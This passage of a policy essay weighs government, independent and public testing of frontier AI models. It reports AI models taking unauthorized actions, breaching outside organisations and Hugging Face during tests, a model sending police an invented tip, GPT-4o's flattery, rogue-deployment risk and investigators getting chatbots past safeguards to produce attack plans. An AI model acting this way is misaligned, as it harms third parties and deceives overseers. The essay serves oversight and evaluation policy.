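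Some critics judged the British arrangement more harshly. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and he wanted independent safety tests to be compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called it "unserious" for an AI strategy to rely on AISI for more than another two years. The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was still working closely with the United States and the companies.

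The dispute seems to have ended quickly. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story from Reuters, which had no immediate reply from Trump's representatives or either company. The report is consistent with Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which dates AISI's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, a month later. Even so, the dispute showed that AISI's early access depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies.

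### Zero Energy

Those November tests used a cyber range, a simulated network on which people or AI agents practise attacks. AISI had spent five months building the range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks, helped review its security design.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An AI agent has to gain administrator control of the research systems. Each of AISI's earlier ranges contained a route that its builders had planted for the attacker. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy has no planted route, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to complete it.

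AISI published the results on 1 December. The figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
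| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told the Guardian, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. If the runs were independent, that result is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. Even that rate would be far above GPT-5.6 Sol's record of no successes.

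AISI listed many caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the test measured only capability. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attacks. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, with no cloud services or real users.

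The most awkward caveat was a setup error that AISI's own review had missed. The error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The results therefore don't show that either model can break in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version and test agents from both outside and inside the network.

AISI thought that a better harness, a larger budget or a human assistant could also have improved the scores, and it described the results as a minimum.

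The NCSC published advice based on these findings the day they appeared. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He expected models with freely downloadable weights to reach a similar level during 2027, and told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. An independent evaluator could have published the same scores, but few could have had a national cyber defence agency review the test and advise the whole country on how to respond.

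Zero Energy offers less support for the argument about warning time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before the public warning. AISI may have told OpenAI and the NCSC about its findings well before it told the public, and the released models had safeguards that the tested ones lacked. Still, a company that first heard about the danger on 1 December had no time to prepare before the models were released.

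State testing can also create risks. In an earlier exercise with seven models and 122 runs, agents took actions that AISI had not authorized, according to its published incident report. AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests with internet access turned off.

### A small centre close to the White House

AISI has money and staff but has difficulty getting access. CAISSI, the American centre, has agreements with the largest developers but little money or staff. According to the Associated Press report, published on 8 November 2026, CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. In April the government dismissed CAISSI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later. The head of CAISSI's parent institute has since also been its acting director, and the centre has stopped publishing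 its research.

The report's main finding concerned CAISSI's independence. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

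The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal policy on AI, also has leadership as its declared purpose. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to him and his chief of staff. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, runs it with three other officials. A government that wants its companies to lead has an interest in what the tests show, even if it sells nothing. It may have a different interest when it tests a foreign competitor's models, as CAISI did with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

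Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role remains for government testing if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators.

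Others quoted in the report argue that a closer tie to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, given that the centre had neither when it was further from the president. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The administration has become somewhat stricter with developers since the summer. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

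None of this refutes the general case, because AISI shows that a state can pay for serious testing and publish results that embarrass a large company. But a tester with no sales to protect still isn't independent unless it has a secure budget, a director whom politicians can't dismiss within a week, and permission to publish bad news.

### One agency for the standard and the verdict

Mingyan Liu raises a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that this concentrates authority, and that nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch mistakes. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that isn't chosen can't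 tell why.

The NSA's role is slightly smaller than the objection implies. The Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark, and the NSA's director must consult several other officials before making a determination. The agencies may also show their assessments to developers, who know their models well and would want to point out any errors. A wrong determination has fairly minor formal consequences for a developer, because the label only leads to a request for up to 30 days' access. After the restrictions of June 2026, however, a developer might reasonably worry that the label will lead to more.

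Government tests would benefit from an outside check, which consulting other officials does not provide. AISI, for example, built the Zero Energy range with a specialist company and had the NCSC review the design, but still made an error that changed what the results mean. Readers can allow for the error because AISI published it. If the NSA's classified benchmark contains a similar error, only people with security clearance could find it, and most of them work for the government that built the test.

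Liu proposes keeping the benchmark secret but adding an assessor. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, to check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they take no money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISSI's parent, would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

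Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. Those contracts are also the plan's weak point, because the centres have working relationships with the agencies whose standards they would check. They would therefore be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of the government.

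## The case for independent evaluators

An evaluator that neither sells AI models nor belongs to a government has no product launch or national lead to protect. METR and Apollo Research also specialise in questions that few other organisations study closely, such as how long an AI system can work alone and whether it would deceive its developer. Because such groups have models from several companies to evaluate, they can test them all the same way and make comparisons that system cards rarely support.

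METR lists 15 reports on particular models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them, and METR produced the other three on its own, all about models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Chinese developers seldom publish safety results, so an outside report adds more to public knowledge of their models than of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and tokens. Donors pay for its work, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

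Developers still almost always test a model before independent evaluators do, so the argument for putting evaluators first is mostly about who gives the first public account. People outside a company usually learn about a new model's risks from the company itself. An independent evaluator with enough access could be the first to tell them what the company would rather leave out.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

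To check a developer's claim that nobody can steal its model's weights, an evaluator would have to examine the company's security and talk to the staff responsible for it. Even a million prompts to the model might not show whether the claim is true.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors rigorously check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge how well its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. For both tasks, they would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would look at the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if it is never released. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

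The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
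| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Auditors take progressively less for granted; at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would matter | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

A good measurement can still give little assurance. For example, METR's conclusion about GPT-5 rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, and METR had to take those answers largely on trust.

Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all expect more work if developers followed the paper's advice. But the paper also proposes restraints on auditors, who would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. A new supervisory body could revoke their accreditation.

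### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them, mainly to check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion. Its first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage. Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, the observed behaviour of released models and a description of its safeguards. METR could also draw on its own measurements of time horizons.

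METR (2026) then reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the 11 February text and a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and it expected similar changes to the public version. METR published its review on 12 March, about a month after Anthropic's report appeared.

The most informative review came in May, when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

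Anthropic cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was a problem. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

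METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but three months passed before an outsider told the public that the published reasons were inadequate.

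Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI behaviour that goes against human intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. METR published its review of that part of the report on 20 October. The outcome seems to have been similar to May's. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

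### METR's own assessments

Because a reviewer starts from the company's argument, they may never ask about a risk that the company left out. METR (2025) therefore planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, then combine the results into an industry-wide assessment.

The first attempt was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's own posts, says that the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence about how well the companies could control AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report.

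METR looked for signs of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026) summarizes the main conclusion that the agents of that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. METR left out more indirect ways that AI might undermine human control.

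None of the four companies could have written this report, because none can inspect its competitors' internal models. The report is therefore some of the best evidence that independent evaluators can compare companies. But it covers only the companies that agreed to take part and the agents they were using during one month.

In November METR published a much deeper study of a single company, Anthropic. METR had spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing the company's internal data and interviewing its employees about how far AI was speeding up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main estimate that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training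 compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

The estimate included three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Including them affects how the trend looks. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic had not yet said whether it agreed.

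METR's evidence has weaknesses too. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR got that figure from interviews and informal Slack polls, six months after it had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. METR's main estimate doesn't depend on the polls, but it uses Anthropic's data and version of a benchmark index. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and that redactions limited how the team could communicate more detailed estimates.

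Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that many of them matched his own. His statement gives some reassurance about METR's accuracy, but it comes from the company under review.

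### From short visits to embedded teams

Evaluators had already spent short periods working on developers' internal systems. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

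On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the pace at which models improve, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day that his company would do likewise. Six days later more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks developers to accept at least five conditions:

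1. Evaluators are independent. The developer doesn't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
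4. The developer can't retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding would survive such conclusions.
5. They get the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Some signatories worked for organisations that wanted to do this kind of evaluation, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, though all signed in a personal capacity.

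### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October. Six METR employees had received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has so far.

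SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to have deep expertise, no shares in the company or financial dependence on it, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The company compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

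METR's terms nearly meet the forum's fifth condition. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture (the design of the underlying neural networks) because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The forum's exception for third parties' data would not cover architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. It also keeps the embedded team separate from METR staff who work with the company on other projects.

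### OpenAI's four agreements

The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November have separate tasks, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz describe:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The two also have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, on monitoring.
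- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

Goodfire's task looks more like technical assistance than evaluation, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. The other three are closer to what *Frontier AI Auditing* describes. Apollo, for instance, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

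UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports the limits on Apollo's access. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion |
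| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints, with relevant code, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |

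OpenAI agreed not to withhold data simply because it might make the company look bad. Within its narrower subject at OpenAI, METR can also set its own priorities for the training run and choose which experiments to do.

### Altman's promise

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

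The rules for conversations may be the most serious restriction. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who is worried about both a safety problem and what a manager might think therefore can't raise the problem privately with the people brought in to look for such problems.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

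The reply about standards is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that evaluators had begun to adopt an existing standard, AEF-1, but no developer has to follow it. The critics are right about the promise itself, because Apollo's team needs permission to talk to OpenAI's staff and an employee normally wouldn't. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments to the White House but not Altman's pledge. He still welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, and hoped that the pilot would lead to the access Altman had described. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access.

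### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's arrangement, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that a team with an employee's access also gets an employee's volume of documents, and that six people who must read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests will inevitably leave something unread. He added that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

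Krell still preferred six evaluators to none, and wanted Anthropic to add more as its models became more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, calling the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

A small team can do a good deal if it chooses what to inspect. Tax inspectors don't read every return, but a company that can't predict which records they will ask for has a reason to keep all of them in order. The METR team at Anthropic seems to have that freedom. Apollo has less of it because it agreed with OpenAI in advance on which claims, models and periods to examine. A small team is also much better at finding a problem than at showing that there isn't one. The size of METR's team would hardly matter if it reported a dangerous practice at Anthropic, but if it reported finding nothing, readers would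 need to know how much it had examined.

Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas an AI developer chooses its outside evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Outside testing can also stop at short notice. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations after a series of incidents. It may have had good reasons, but the decision was the company's. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also hesitate to embarrass the developer.

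The best reply is that once a company has publicly praised embedded evaluators, it can't easily withdraw their access without facing questions from journalists, politicians and its own staff. This protects METR more than it protects a less well-known organisation in Anthropic's first tier, whose departure few people would notice.

### Tests that reached real systems

More outside testing also creates more chances for a test to go wrong. In 2026, tests involving outside partners reached the systems of unrelated organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. According to a critic whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration,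 not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position.

Both explanations could be partly true. A misconfigured test may give a model a route to the internet, but what the model does there is still a finding about the model. The distinction makes little difference to an organisation whose systems were breached.

Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. A group that holds test results for unreleased models and secrets from several companies will attract more attacks, and it has far less money for security than the companies do.

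These are reasons for better security and stricter test setups, but they don't count much in favour of leaving tests to developers. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally at OpenAI. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes another case, from Anthropic's internal evaluations. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been told to create and carry out sample tasks on web pages, found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. According to Anthropic, the message was caught by a spam filter and never reached the investigation. Anthropic then restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

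### The White House Accord and California law

Binding commitments would make it harder for companies to end outside scrutiny. The closest national equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. UA.News lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

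The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. On OpenAI's reading, a company can work towards the accord while giving evaluators much less than employee-like access. Anthropic gave METR wider access after signing the same accord, so the companies' own choices explain the difference between the two arrangements.

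As signed in 2025, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. This makes it harder for a company to imply that outsiders have checked a model when they haven't, but the law as signed doesn't require the company to hire an evaluator or give one any particular access.

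California is also using the courts. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over internal documents, including ones OpenAI could have withheld from Apollo.

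## The case for testing by the public

METR and Apollo Research need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but nobody needs permission once a model is on sale or its weights are public. Academics and supporters of open models argue that the public, a much larger group, finds problems that a hand-picked team would miss.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written for California's governor, who had asked for advice on AI in September 2024. It argues that testers without a contract are more numerous, diverse and independent than a developer and its contractors. Many of the report's authors work at universities, whose researchers would benefit from its recommendations.

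A large number of testers matters most for finding rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A team that tries 1,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one, whereas a million users with one conversation each will see about ten. Someone still has to recognise the answer as dangerous and tell others. This is partly why diversity among testers matters. A developer's staff are often very different from the people AI is most likely to harm, and may not think of the questions those people would ask.

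Public testers also use the same product as everyone else, with its safeguards, standing instructions and memory of earlier chats, and they can notice problems that all earlier testers missed. This testing is useful because developers disclose little about what happens after release. In a 2024 index of 14 large developers, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, the average score for transparency about a model's effects in use was 15 per cent.

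### Benchmarks, probing and downloaded weights

Benchmark organisations, such as Epoch AI and ARC Prize, run released models on a fixed set of problems and publish the scores. They can test every company's model with the same questions and settings, and another group that has the questions can repeat the test. One such benchmark, AfroBench, comes from the African research community Masakhane and covers 64 African languages. Adan and colleagues note that many of its tasks are adapted from English datasets, so a low score may reflect a poor adaptation rather than a weak model. Public leaderboards can also mislead if a developer privately tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best result.

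Other researchers and users probe a model without a standard set of questions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help in scenarios such as school shootings and political assassinations. Only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers. A finding about one model can matter to other companies, because a jailbreak that works on one language model often works on others.

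Downloadable weights give testers the most freedom. A researcher can keep an exact copy of the model, repeat a test years later, retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and study its internal activations. The developer can't end the work by closing an account. But the same freedom helps people who want to misuse the model, a trade-off Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge.

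Some tests of downloaded weights are too expensive for most outsiders, such as OpenAI's retraining experiment on gpt-oss. Publishing weights also doesn't guarantee open reporting on safety. Developers of open models scored better on average in the 2024 index, especially on how they built their models. But DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, got an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

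### GPT-4o and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had passed the company's internal checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

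OpenAI's automated tests of the update, which covered the model's personality and skills such as maths and coding, generally produced good results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

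Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained that the model had become fawning, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from its own monitoring, which included user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

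Users deserve credit for this, but they had also contributed to the problem. OpenAI had begun training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then measured approval again, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that was too agreeable. For this kind of problem, a few hundred detailed complaints may be more useful than a very large number of ratings, because a written complaint can explain what was wrong with an answer.

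OpenAI accepted much of the criticism. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when the metrics were good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already promised more ways for users to test models before release. It also noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, which suggests how many people a faulty update could reach over a weekend.

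### Four chatbots and the Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026. Although GAO is part of the government, it used paid accounts and didn't tell the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators then randomly assigned two of them to a mass-casualty scenario and two to a scenario involving an attack on the electrical grid.

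The investigators' requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them each time. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and found them largely viable. The plans also contained mistakes, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that didn't match a scheduled event.

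GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between the platforms. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO ran one test per model. A chatbot that complied only one time in twenty could have failed a single test by chance. Four such chatbots would be very unlikely to all fail, so the four failures are much better evidence about the group than about any one product.

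Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline. To measure uplift, meaning how much a tool adds to what a person could do without it, GAO would have needed a comparison group that planned the same attacks using, say, an ordinary search engine. GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. Yet its summary says that the chatbots combined existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The figure of hours comes from the tests, but GAO did not measure how long the planning would take without a chatbot.

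OpenAI asked which details in the plans came from ChatGPT, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. GAO cited its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. That narrower finding seems solid, and unlike AISI's Zero Energy results, it concerns the products that customers get.

Claude looks better in the study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but the two results are compatible. Claude may well discourage a teenager who asks for help with a shooting and still give in to a professional investigator who keeps trying for hours.

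GAO withheld its prompts and didn't disclose which chatbot had produced which plan, so nobody outside GAO can easily repeat its tests. Withholding these details was sensible, given the subject, but it removed one of the usual advantages of public testing. Even Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI had enough material to take the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses and rerun them on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO did not verify these results, and the rerun can't show how often the model that GAO tested would have complied.

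### What the public finds late or not at all

Public testing starts when people can already be hurt. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, but users had it in the meantime. GAO tested the chatbots in spring but didn't release its findings until mid-November. By then, all four companies said they had improved their products. A malicious person who found the same weaknesses in May would have had about six months before the public learned of them.

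The model may also change during a study. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A researcher who tested the model on 20, 26 and 30 April would have seen the flattering version only on 26 April, and could easily have attributed the difference to chance. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it a year earlier. After the rollback, it promised to announce even subtle changes. Once a company retires a model whose weights it never released, outsiders can no longer check old results.

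Some dangers arise before there is a product to test. Customers could not have warned of the Hugging Face break-in, for example. Bommasani and colleagues point out that biosecurity rules cover work inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves it. The public also can't test a model like Claude Mythos 5.1 if only approved partners have it. Adding more volunteers can't replace having someone inside the company to catch these risks.

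### A safe harbour for researchers

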